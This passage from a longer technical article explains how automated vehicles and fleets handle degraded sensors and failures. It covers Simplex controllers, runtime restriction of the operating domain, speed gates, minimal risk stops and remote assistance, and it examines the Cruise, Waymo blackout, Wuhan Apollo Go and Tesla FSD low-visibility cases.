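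The waiting time is a dwell time like the one for the shuttle's posture. Without it, rapid switching could make the robot swing from side to side even if each controller is stable alone. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) treats the switching logic as critical to the architecture and says that this logic depends on how well engineers can describe the recoverable region. The slow controller will do much of the driving if their estimate is too small, and will take over too late to help if it is too large.

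The fallback controller doesn't have to do everything the main one does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex, where the fallback only has to maintain or restore safety. The shuttle's fallback might follow its lane slowly and brake for obstacles, without being able to overtake or keep to a timetable, so it would be much easier to verify than the main controller.

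In simulation, Jäger and colleagues' combined controller kept the robot safe and performed about as well as established methods, but their field tests were only preliminary.

Simplex works best when the controller is unreliable but the information about the world is sound. The shuttle has a sound controller but unreliable information. If mud hides a pedestrian, the predicted state looks safe and the decision module does not switch. Switching would not help anyway if the fallback controller used the same camera. According to *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026), anyone who claims safety on the basis of Simplex must still analyse what the two controllers share, including sensors, power and processors, and show that the decision module detects hazards early enough and that the fallback can keep the system safe.

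### Restricting the conditions instead

The controller doesn't need to change if the shuttle can still drive well in easier conditions. *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, 2018) proposed the design described earlier, in which a manager narrows the ODD while the vehicle is running. Colwell's University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, gives the aim as keeping as much functionality as possible after a failure. If a sensor failure shortens the vehicle's detection range, for example, the vehicle can continue wherever the shorter range is enough. The thesis also reports a working implementation on the university's research vehicle.

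Combining restrictions is harder than applying one. Suppose the shuttle's makers permit driving with a muddy camera only in light rain or dry weather, and driving without radar only in daylight. With both faults, they could at most permit driving in daylight with no more than light rain. Even that may be too permissive, because the shuttle may have relied on its radar to cope with a muddy camera. The makers therefore need to judge the combination separately.

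In *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, Nolte and colleagues review Colwell's design and note that it left open how the restrictions would reach the software that plans the driving. They want a vehicle to adapt its plans to its remaining capabilities, for instance by choosing not to overtake. Such decisions can take seconds, so the vehicle also needs a much faster reaction to critical errors, and this may require a separate fallback layer.

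Even a correct restriction can come too late. German drivers learn to leave a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, so 50 metres at 100 km/h, and they leave more when it rains. *Safety implications of transitioning through operational design domains*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, points out that an automated vehicle lacks this instinct and follows whatever safety model it has. It warns that adapting the vehicle's behaviour on the road may not always be possible, or may not reduce the risk enough. A vehicle that enters a sudden downpour at 100 km/h needs time to open a larger gap, and until then it follows at a distance meant for a dry road.

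### Conditional certificates

A conditional safety certificate links each permission to the evidence that supports it. Engineers write down a guarantee and the conditions under which it holds, and the vehicle checks those conditions as it drives. For the shuttle, one guarantee might be "stops in time for pedestrians at up to 40 km/h", provided that all sensors are clean, it is daylight and rainfall is at most 2.5 mm per hour. If the rain gauge breaks, the vehicle must treat the guarantee as lost.

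Sljivo and colleagues use contracts of this kind for their convoys of cars. A strong contract contains conditions that must hold wherever the car operates. A weak contract adds a further guarantee that applies only when further conditions hold, such as a working radio link. The contracts define a ranked series of modes, and each car uses the best one available:

| Mode | What the car relies on | Gap to the car ahead |
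|---|---|---|
| Platoon | Radio messages from the leader and the car ahead, plus its own distance sensor | Short |
| Cooperative cruise control | Radio messages from the car ahead, plus its own distance sensor | Medium |
| Adaptive cruise control | Its own distance sensor | Long |
| Waiting for the driver | A driver who takes over in time | None maintained automatically |
| Failed | Its ability to slow gently to a standstill | None maintained automatically |

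Engineers have to justify each mode separately. They must first show that the mode is safe when nothing is wrong. Then, for each relevant failure, they must show that the car changes mode under the right conditions and that the new mode is safe with that failure present. Sljivo and colleagues start with single failures and leave combinations aside.

The analysis also covers the transition between two modes. When a car loses its radio link, its software immediately sets a longer target gap, but the car takes time to drop back. If the car ahead brakes hard during that time, the two could collide. Engineers therefore have to estimate how often these transitions occur and how long they last, even if both modes are safe once the car has settled into them.

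### Giving the decision to a remote operator

Some designs leave part of the decision to a person. A connected dependability cage is a set of on-board monitors linked to a control centre. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) tested one for parcel delivery vans. The cage uses the van's speed and steering to calculate a safe zone that must be free of obstacles, and reports an obstacle if it counts too many lidar returns there. It also measures the sharpness of the camera image, which drops if leaves cover the lens or the light is poor.

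If either check fails, the van makes an emergency stop and alerts the control centre. From there the operator can choose among the other modes:

| Mode | Who drives | When the van uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomous driving | The software | Both checks pass, and after a stop the operator has confirmed that the problem is over |
| Limited autonomous driving | The software, while the operator watches | An object narrows the road, and the operator permits a smaller safety distance |
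| Manual driving | The operator | The software cannot complete the task |
| Emergency stop | Nobody | There is an obstacle in the safe zone, or the camera image is not sharp enough |

The van can reduce its own autonomy but needs a person to restore it. After a blocked camera, for example, the operator asks someone near the van to clean the lens, checks the live image, and only then permits full autonomy. This keeps the van from resuming full autonomy when a monitor wrongly reports a recovery, but it takes up the operator's time.

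Limited autonomous driving is an unusual degraded mode because it relaxes a safety rule. The van stopped because a dustbin was inside its safe zone, and the operator shrinks the zone to get it moving again. This could be reasonable at low speed with someone watching, since the original distance may be impossible to keep on a narrow street. But the mode depends on the operator noticing a problem over a video link and stopping the van in time.

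Aniculaesei and colleagues built the mode logic so that a program called a model checker could search all the logic's possible states for violations of the safety requirements. They claim that the van stays safe during a handover, assuming negligible delays between the sensors, the software and the control centre. The proof covers only the mode logic, so it cannot show that the sharpness check will detect a particular patch of mud.

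The tests used a one-eighth-scale model car and then a full-sized electric vehicle on a track in Brunswick. When the researchers covered the vehicle's camera with a translucent bag, the cage requested an emergency stop. They also drove the vehicle towards a stationary object at 5 to 20 m/s. After they adjusted the settings, the cage detected the object and requested the stop 1 metre before impact. If that distance is meant literally, the request came too late, because hard braking at 8 m/s² takes 1.6 metres from 5 m/s and 25 metres from 20 m/s, not counting any delay.

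The paper appeared in 2025, but the project behind it ended in June 2021. The evaluation was qualitative and showed that the modes and handovers work in a few prepared scenes, but not how often the cage would stop a van unnecessarily. That frequency matters because the design treats every violation as critical, so a leaf on the lens leads to an emergency stop. Aniculaesei and colleagues plan to distinguish less serious failures and to let the van switch to limited autonomous driving without stopping first.

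### A speed limit for the muddy shuttle

A speed gate is a milder response to a blocked camera. The shuttle must be able to stop within the distance at which it reliably detects a pedestrian, which we can call its reliable range. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s², a rate chosen with standing passengers in mind, the distance it needs at a speed of *v* metres per second is

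*d* = 0.5*v* + *v*²/6

The first term is the distance travelled before braking begins, and the second is the braking distance, *v*²/(2 × 3). With a reliable range of 30 metres, the shuttle may drive at up to 12 m/s, or 43 km/h, because 0.5 × 12 + 12²/6 = 30. If mud halves the range to 15 metres, the limit falls to about 8.1 m/s, or 29 km/h. The limit falls by only about a third because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

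The table gives the limits for several ranges, rounded down. The last column is for a shuttle whose brakes are also weak.

| Reliable range | Limit with braking at 3 m/s² | Limit with braking at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 43 km/h | 36 km/h |
| 20 m | 34 km/h | 28 km/h |
| 15 m | 29 km/h | 24 km/h |
| 10 m | 23 km/h | 19 km/h |

The gate should apply the lowest limit in force. With clean cameras, the shuttle's sensing range would permit 43 km/h, but its makers tested it only up to 40, so 40 is the limit. This afternoon its sensing range is 15 metres, but it is travelling at 30 km/h and needs 15.7 metres to stop, so it should slow down slightly.

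Slowing down also takes time. If a lump of mud hit the lens while the shuttle was doing 40 km/h, the blockage detector would first need time to notice it. Braking to 29 km/h at the normal rate would then take a second, during which the shuttle would travel about 10 metres. Until it slowed to 29 km/h, the shuttle could not stop within its reliable range. Sljivo and colleagues found the same kind of interval between the modes of their cars.

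The formula covers only a pedestrian who is standing in the shuttle's path and whom the sensors could detect from that distance. It doesn't cover someone who steps out from behind a parked van 5 metres ahead, or a cyclist riding towards the shuttle.

The makers have driven the shuttle at 29 km/h, but only with clean cameras and never in moderate rain. The 15 metres is therefore an estimate, and the limit calculated from it is only as reliable. To support the estimate, the makers would have to dirty the lens in different places, spray the shuttle with water, and measure how far away it detects people and whether it stops in time. They should also test the slow mode in traffic, where impatient drivers may overtake and cut in.

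One way to organise such tests is to divide the ODD into smaller parts in advance. The teleoperation paper describes a proposal by Koopman and colleagues for "μ-ODDs", each with its own driving behaviour, such as slower, more careful driving on icy roads. If the makers had tested "one camera obscured, light rain, up to 29 km/h" as a separate part, the speed gate would move the shuttle between tested states, rather than from one untested state to a slower one as it does now.

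### When a restriction is worth its cost

Every gate needs a threshold, and a simple rule for setting it compares two costs. Restrict the system when

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of a harmful event that the restriction would prevent, *H* is the cost of that event and *C* is the cost of the restriction. Dividing both sides by *H* gives the threshold, *p* > *C*/*H*.

Suppose that a collision with a pedestrian would cost €2 million. These hypothetical figures give a different threshold for each restriction:

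| Restriction | Cost | Worth imposing if it prevents more than |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down for one loop | €20 | 1 collision in 100,000 loops |
| Refuse to start a loop | €50 | 1 collision in 40,000 loops |
| Stop midway | €500 | 1 collision in 4,000 loops |

The table shows why the same muddy camera can justify keeping a shuttle in the depot but not stopping one on the road. If refusing to start would prevent a collision once in 20,000 loops, the shuttle should stay in the depot. If the camera became muddy on the way and stopping would prevent collisions at the same rate, the shuttle should slow down and carry on to the next stop. Stopping has such serious consequences in this example that it should be a last resort, and they would be worse if the stopped shuttle was a hazard.

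Many people will object to putting a price on an injured pedestrian, as this rule does. An operator who counts only its own costs will also set *H* too low, because it pays for the delays but the pedestrian suffers the collision. A town can deal with this by setting a maximum risk that operators may not exceed, however much they would save, and applying the rule only below that maximum.

The more difficult quantity is *p*, because nobody knows it exactly. If the costs are right, the rule needs only the average of all the values that *p* might have, weighted by how likely each is. The trouble is that this average can be far above the most likely value. Suppose the makers think there is a 90% chance that slowing down would prevent only 1 collision in 200,000 loops. They also see a 10% chance that mud affects the cameras much more than they expect, in which case it would prevent 1 in 5,000.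 The average is

0.9 × 1/200,000 + 0.1 × 1/5,000 ≈ 1/41,000

The most likely value is half the threshold for slowing down, but the average is more than twice the threshold, so the shuttle should slow down. A gate that used only the most likely value would let it continue at full speed.

Noise in the estimates is another reason for a margin. If a monitor estimates *p* for every trip and the gate permits those with low estimates, some trips will pass only because their estimates were too low. The real risk on the permitted trips will therefore tend to be higher than estimated.

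Operators can add a margin by replacing *p* with an upper bound, such as one with a 95% chance of being above the true value. The size of the margin then depends on how much evidence they have. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 loops without a collision. With only 3,000 collision-free loops, the upper bound would be about 1 in 1,000, which would rule out even finishing the trip under the thresholds above. Makers therefore have to use evidence that accumulates faster than collisions, such as detection ranges and late stops. Better tests would lower the bound and let the shuttle do more, which gives makers a reason to run them.

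### When a gate is too tight

A large margin is not always the cautious choice, because restricting a system can also cause harm. An automated insulin delivery device, for example, has no harmless way to stop, because people with type 1 diabetes need insulin all the time. Too little lets their blood sugar rise, while too much can lower it so far that they lose consciousness.

An automated insulin delivery device consists of a glucose sensor, a pump and a program that adjusts the insulin every few minutes. If readings stop arriving or look implausible, the program cannot safely keep adjusting the dose. Some devices then enter a limited mode, in which the pump delivers insulin at a cautious rate regardless of the current glucose level. Devices may also leave automatic control if the program has delivered insulin at its maximum or minimum rate for a long time, which can indicate a blocked tube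 or a faulty sensor. In manual mode, the pump follows a rate programmed in advance, and the patient has to measure their glucose, calculate doses and make corrections.

Strict conditions for automatic control make the device leave that mode at the first sign that something may be wrong. This avoids some wrong doses but gives the patient more work, often at night, and a patient who is woken too often may switch the automation off for good. The balance between these effects can change. Suppose the risk of dangerously low blood sugar is 2% on a night in manual mode.

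| Gate | Nights in automatic mode | Risk on those nights | Average risk per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 1% | 1.05% |
| Tight | 80% | 0.9% | 1.12% |
| Tight, and a third of patients give up automation | 53% | 0.9% | 1.41% |

The tight gate makes automatic mode safer but raises patients' overall risk, because they spend more nights without automatic mode. Designers who measured safety only while automatic mode was running would wrongly choose the tight gate.

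A control room could have a similar problem. If a shuttle requests permission to continue after every splash on a lens, a busy supervisor may start to approve the requests without looking at the image. The gate would offer little protection when a splash does hide a pedestrian. The operator can check for this by recording how often each gate restricts a shuttle, how often a technician then finds a real problem, and how quickly supervisors approve the requests. If supervisors approve almost everything within two seconds, an automatic speed limit would probably protect pedestrians better than another request.

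## Bringing the system to a stop, and what happens when many stop at once

If no gate lets the shuttle continue its trip, it needs a fallback. Suppose its radar fails while mud still covers part of the front left camera, and its makers have ruled out carrying on with both problems. The fallback then goes through six steps:

1. The radar failure changes the shuttle's posture, and the gates withdraw permission to continue the trip.
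2. The shuttle asks a person for help if one is available. A Level 3 car would ask its driver to take over, but the shuttle can only ask the supervisor. It begins to slow down without waiting for an answer.
3. If no answer arrives within a set time, such as ten seconds, the shuttle chooses a manoeuvre that its remaining parts can perform.
4. It comes to a standstill, applies the parking brake and switches on its hazard lights.
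5. It tells the supervisor and the passengers that it has stopped, and why.
6. It stays there until someone has dealt with the cause and permits it to drive again, or until a tow truck collects it.

The time limit in the third step keeps the shuttle from being stranded in a junction when the supervisor is busy. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, lists an unanswered request to a human driver as a reason for abandoning a trip.

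BSI also made its definition of the minimal risk condition more modest during 2020. In January, it was a state that minimised the likelihood of a collision. By June, it was a stable, stopped condition that reduced the risk of a crash. SAE International's definitions date from April 2021, and the version it shares with the standards body ISO is due for revision.

### Choosing where to stop

BSI's *Intelligent transport systems* describes an ISO project to classify the manoeuvres that bring a vehicle to its minimal risk condition. The first part covers the two simplest, a straight stop and a stop in lane. Better places to stop require more of the vehicle:

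| Stop | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes | The vehicle leaves its lane on a bend |
| Stop in lane | Brakes, steering, and detection of the lane and of obstacles ahead | Another vehicle runs into the back of it |
| Pull over | All of the above, a view to the side and behind, and a way to find free space | It hits a cyclist alongside |
| Continue to a safer place | Almost everything that normal driving requires, though perhaps at lower speed | Another part fails on the way |

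Reaching a better place also takes longer. From 30 km/h, the shuttle can brake to a standstill in about 3 seconds, but it needs 48 seconds to reach a bus stop 400 metres away. If it stopped in its lane instead, it might stand there for 20 minutes until a technician arrived, 25 times as long as the drive to the bus stop. Assuming the bus stop is safe, driving there is safer overall unless each second of driving is more than 25 times as dangerous as a second spent standing in the lane. Driving on might therefore be safer with a muddy camera on a quiet street, but probably not with failing brakes.

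According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, China's new mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, requires a Level 4 vehicle to stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its current lane, depending on how severe the failure is. A Level 3 car must be able to change lanes during the stopping manoeuvre, and its driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the powertrain. The restart requirement prevents the car from returning straight to automatic mode when a fault briefly clears. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

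### Whether a stop in an unsafe place counts as success

The UN's draft regulation on automated driving is less specific. It sets out when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it should get there or what the end state should be. United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (ADS stands for automated driving system) summarises a proposal for the accompanying guidance, under which the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. The proposal's examples are stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space.

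A vehicle standing in the fast lane with its parking brake on would match that description. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from April, argues that the regulation requires a report when a vehicle fails to reach the condition, but not when it reaches the condition in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. It also points out that the regulation never defines an unsafe place.

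SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), filed on the same day, states that after leaving its ODD, every automated vehicle must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not it has a user who can take over. Under the two proposals, however, the manufacturer would not have to report that a vehicle failed to stop in such a location.

SAE has a reasonable point about definitions. Without an agreed definition, two manufacturers could count the same stop differently, and stopping in its lane may be the best option for a vehicle whose steering has failed. But a fleet that always stopped in live traffic lanes could then report no failed fallbacks. Manufacturers could avoid arguing over the word "unsafe" by recording where each vehicle stopped, for example in a traffic lane, in a junction, on the shoulder or in a parking space.

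The UN group has also not settled how vehicles with a fallback user should differ from those without one. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the group's experts recommended deleting an explanation of one paragraph on this subject because they had not fully explored the differences.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Moving a vehicle to a better stopping place can be much worse than leaving it where it is. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated and found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*.

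The taxi then ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi's software misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. The taxi dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), causing severe injuries. Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors that led the taxi to continue instead of making an emergency stop. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position.

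Pulling over after a light side impact makes sense because it clears the lane. The taxi's manoeuvre suited the crash its software had inferred, so better brakes or steering would not have helped. But the taxi had already stopped, and moving again safely, unlike staying put, required knowing what was underneath it.

After a collision, a vehicle should therefore need stronger evidence that it is safe to move. Under the hypothetical figures from the previous section, a shuttle should move after an impact only if the chance of a person being underneath is below 1 in 4,000. Software that has just misjudged an impact cannot be trusted to estimate that chance, so a remote operator would first have to check cameras that show the area around and under the vehicle.

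Cruise's early reports had a similar gap. Fortune reports that Cruise told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. That account would have described a successful fallback, because it left out that the car then dragged her while pulling over. Smith (2024) notes that the company's 30-day report to the federal road safety agency did mention both the pullover and the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledged that one reason given was that it had not disclosed the car's second movement at a meeting the morning after the crash.

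### When one event affects the whole fleet

Correlated degradation occurs when a single cause, such as a storm, a power cut, a lost mobile network or a faulty software update, degrades many vehicles at once. Mud, by contrast, usually affects one vehicle at a time.

The average number of requests for help does not show the risk that many vehicles will need it at once. Suppose that each of 200 vehicles has a 1% chance of needing help in any ten-minute period. If their problems are independent, an average of two vehicles will need help per period, and more than ten will need it in fewer than one period in 100,000. If the same 1% comes entirely from events that affect every vehicle, the average is still two, but all 200 will need help at once in one period in 100. An operator with enough staff for ten requests would almost always cope in the first case, but in the second it would be overwhelmed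 whenever such an event occurred.

### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars may still ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came faster than staff could answer them, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply.

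Waymo (2026) gave details in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, after first claiming that the stoppage data were confidential. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm. It resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

The fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. According to the filing, some stops had other causes, such as congestion, and without reviewing each stop nobody can be certain that the car needed help.

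*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county transport authority (SFCTA), and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both give a figure of more than 1,500 robotaxis. That figure appears to be the number of stops, not vehicles. The 829 vehicles in the area stopped about twice each on average.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED reports that one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

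Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The 7,000 crossings support his view, as does Waymo's statement that its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. But the procedure was also part of the cars' design. Waymo had introduced it early on, and a check that takes little staff time in a small fleet can occupy all the available staff in a large one.

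Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. SFCTA lists further changes, including more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. At the hearing, Waymo gave no figure for additional staff. A state law gave operators until 1 July 2026 to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds. KQED later reported that a city supervisor had demanded an explanation for another traffic breakdown, on 4 July, which may have had a different cause.

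### Wuhan, March 2026

The robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police began receiving calls about them at 8:57 pm on 31 March. The police statement covered by The Star's *Wuhan police* (2026) gave no number of vehicles. A traffic officer in a video gave the figure of at least 100, according to The Express Tribune (2026). That would be about a tenth of the city's fleet, since ForkLog's *Apollo Go Robotaxi Malfunction Leads to Road Accidents* reports more than 1,000 Apollo Go cars there.

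Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. The doors could open, but GDN Online reports that some people hesitated to get out into heavy traffic. The police reported no injuries. ForkLog quotes a journalist who wrote that the stopped cars caused crashes and that one passenger took 30 minutes to reach customer service.

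The police gave a system failure as the preliminary cause. According to EVMagz, customer service staff blamed "network abnormalities", which Baidu had not confirmed at that point. A car that has only lost its connection should still be able to drive itself to the roadside, unless its makers built it to depend on the network, but a car whose driving software has failed may only be able to stop in its lane.

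Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities suspended new robotaxi licences, called for a review and stopped companies from adding vehicles to their fleets. A smaller fleet limits how many cars can stop together but does not make a shared failure less likely.

### How quickly remote help runs out

Suppose 200 vehicles request help within ten minutes, and a control centre has 20 operators who each need two minutes per request. Each operator can handle five requests in those ten minutes, so 100 vehicles get help and 100 are left waiting. Clearing the backlog takes another ten minutes, even if no more requests arrive.

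In a power cut, more requests do arrive, because a vehicle that gets past one dark junction soon reaches another. Suppose that the 200 vehicles drive for five minutes between dark junctions and ask for help at every one. The operators can release ten vehicles a minute. At that rate, 50 vehicles are driving at any moment, 20 are receiving help and 130 are waiting. Each vehicle waits 13 minutes for every five minutes it drives, and this continues until the power returns or the operator changes something. The table compares possible changes, ignoring random variation:

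| Operators | When vehicles ask | Driving | Receiving help | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | At every dark junction | 50 | 20 | 130 |
| 40 | At every dark junction | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 58 | At every dark junction | 143 | 57 | 0 |
| 20 | At one dark junction in four | 182 | 18 | 0 |

Cutting the requests by three quarters shortens the queue as much as almost tripling the staff. This is the reason to mark a region as blacked out, as Waymo now does. But the change relaxes a check in every vehicle at once. If the software misjudges dark junctions more often than its tests suggested, the whole fleet will be prone to that mistake during the same blackout.

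The example's ratio of one operator for every ten vehicles is high. KQED reports that Waymo has 70 operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, or one for every 43. That may be plenty on an ordinary day, because few vehicles need help at the same time.

Regulators have only begun to deal with this. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group lists remote assistance among the topics that the first version of its rules does not address.

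### A posture for the fleet

The vehicles' posture messages would not reveal the queue, because each waiting vehicle could correctly report clean sensors, working brakes and an open request for help. The operator therefore also has to track a posture for the whole fleet, based on the number of requests per minute, the longest wait, the number of staff on duty and the share of requests with the same cause.

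Gates can then act on that posture. For example, once the wait exceeds one minute, the dispatch software could stop sending vehicles into the blacked-out area and instruct nearby vehicles to park before they reach a dark junction. In the example with 200 requests, the wait would exceed one minute within about two minutes of the surge. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests began to surge.

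The fleet's posture should also include each vehicle's location. Stanford CIS points out that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they could waste time on a blocked car while the car blocking it waits further down the queue. They should free a car in an ambulance's path before either of these.

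Fleet-wide commands reach only the vehicles that still have a connection. The San Francisco outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Each vehicle therefore needs its own rule for losing contact. If it has received no recent confirmation that an operator is available, it should treat operators as unavailable and park before it reaches a junction where it might need their help.

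## Warning the person responsible

A driverless shuttle can park and wait for its supervisor, but a car with a Level 2 system can't. At that level the system steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises it, so the driver is the fallback. If fog degrades the cameras and the driver hasn't noticed, the system has to warn the driver early enough for them to take over.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which the European Union applies to driver control assistance systems, makes the driver responsible at all times. It also accepts that a system may not recognise some environmental conditions. Its introduction says that the better a system works, the more drivers trust it and the less they supervise it. Drivers may therefore be least prepared for a warning in a car that rarely needs to give one.

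### What a warning should contain

The posture message in the shuttle's log has seven fields for each cause, which is too many to read at motorway speed. A person who has to act needs to know what the system has lost, what still works, what to do, and how soon to do it.

| | Driver of a Level 2 car entering fog | Supervisor of the muddy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | The cameras' view beyond 50 metres | Part of the front left camera's view |
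| Still working | Steering and brakes | Three cameras, radar and lidar; the shuttle has slowed to 29 km/h |
| Action | Take the wheel and slow to 60 km/h | Look at the camera image and decide whether the shuttle may leave the next stop |
| Deadline | Now | Before the next stop, where the shuttle will otherwise wait |

Without the second row, a driver may wrongly believe that the car will still brake for obstacles and wait for it to do so, or may believe that everything has failed and wrench the wheel.

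The third row should name the action that removes the danger. "Take over" is incomplete in fog, because a driver who takes the wheel and keeps going at 90 km/h is hardly safer than before. A spoken sentence lasts two or three seconds, so the car should first use a sound and one or two words to prompt the driver to brake, and play the explanation afterwards.

### The time budget for a car in fog

A warning is early enough if

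detection time + alert time + response time ≤ latest moment at which the action still works

Suppose a car is travelling at 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second, when it enters fog in which both the driver and the cameras can see only 50 metres. A lorry has broken down 200 metres into the fog, so it comes into view after 150 metres. If the car is still travelling at 90 km/h, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² will hit the lorry at about 65 km/h. From 60 km/h, the same driver would stop in 40 metres, 10 metres short of the lorry.

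The car therefore has to be down to 60 km/h when the lorry appears. Slowing from 90 to 60 at 3 m/s² takes 58 metres, so the driver has to begin within 92 metres of the edge of the fog, which the car reaches in 3.7 seconds. Detection and the alert use up part of that time:

| Detection time | Alert time | Time left for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.2 s | 2.5 s |
| 2 s | 0.2 s | 1.5 s |
| 3 s | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
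| 6 s, when the lorry comes into view | 0.2 s | None |

Making the monitor wait two extra seconds to filter out brief noise would use up most of the driver's available time. A monitor that recognised the fog bank from 100 metres away would give the driver four more seconds, which is more than any improvement inside the fog could add.

Designers also have to decide how slow a response the time budget should allow for. Suppose half of all drivers begin to slow within 2 seconds of an alert and 95% within 4.3 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses (a lognormal distribution). If the budget leaves 2.5 seconds, about a third of drivers will respond too late, even though the typical driver responds in time. An average response time is therefore a poor basis for a deadline, particularly if it was measured in attentive volunteers who expected a warning.

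Taking hold of the wheel is easier to measure than understanding the situation. A driver can have both hands on the wheel within a second and still not know that there is a lorry ahead. An experiment on warnings should measure when the driver starts the right action, such as braking, and whether that action is enough.

An attentive driver can usually see fog without a warning, but may assume that the car would slow down if it needed to. Drivers are less able to judge the cameras' view in low sun, because they can lower a visor and see the road while glare still obscures a camera's view. They cannot see a film of dust on a lens at all.

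UN Regulation No 171 requires systems to check that drivers are watching the road or holding the wheel, and to stop the car if drivers ignore warnings. The regulation states that this monitoring cannot directly detect a driver whose mind is not on driving. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that, according to Tesla's manual, its camera-based driver monitoring does not activate if sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Low sun could therefore dazzle the cameras that watch the road and also lead the driver to put on sunglasses, which could disable the monitoring.

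### The US investigation of Tesla

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), a Level 2 system despite its name, warns drivers in time. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four reports of crashes in poor visibility. It closed that evaluation on 18 March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). On the same day, in a second document with the same title, it opened an engineering analysis, the more advanced stage that can precede a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

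In mid-2021, Tesla began removing radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone. At that time it developed what NHTSA calls a "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and alert the driver. The alleged defect is that, in poor visibility, the system fails to detect degraded camera performance and warn the driver appropriately.

NHTSA has counted nine crashes in its investigation of Tesla's FSD in low visibility, including one that was fatal and another that caused an injury. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the person killed was a pedestrian. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, which left drivers almost no time to respond. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes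 in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it. It also planned to analyse six more recent incidents.

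The three-out-of-nine figure, which Jalopnik calls a failing grade, doesn't measure how often the updated system detects poor visibility, because the sample includes only crashes. If a warning comes in time and the driver slows down, there is usually no crash for NHTSA to review. The crashes show that the original system sometimes missed conditions it should have detected, but not how often. However, Tesla's analysis found only that the update "may have affected" three of the crashes, not that it would have prevented them, and that it would have made no difference in the other six.

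The claims in this case differ in standing:

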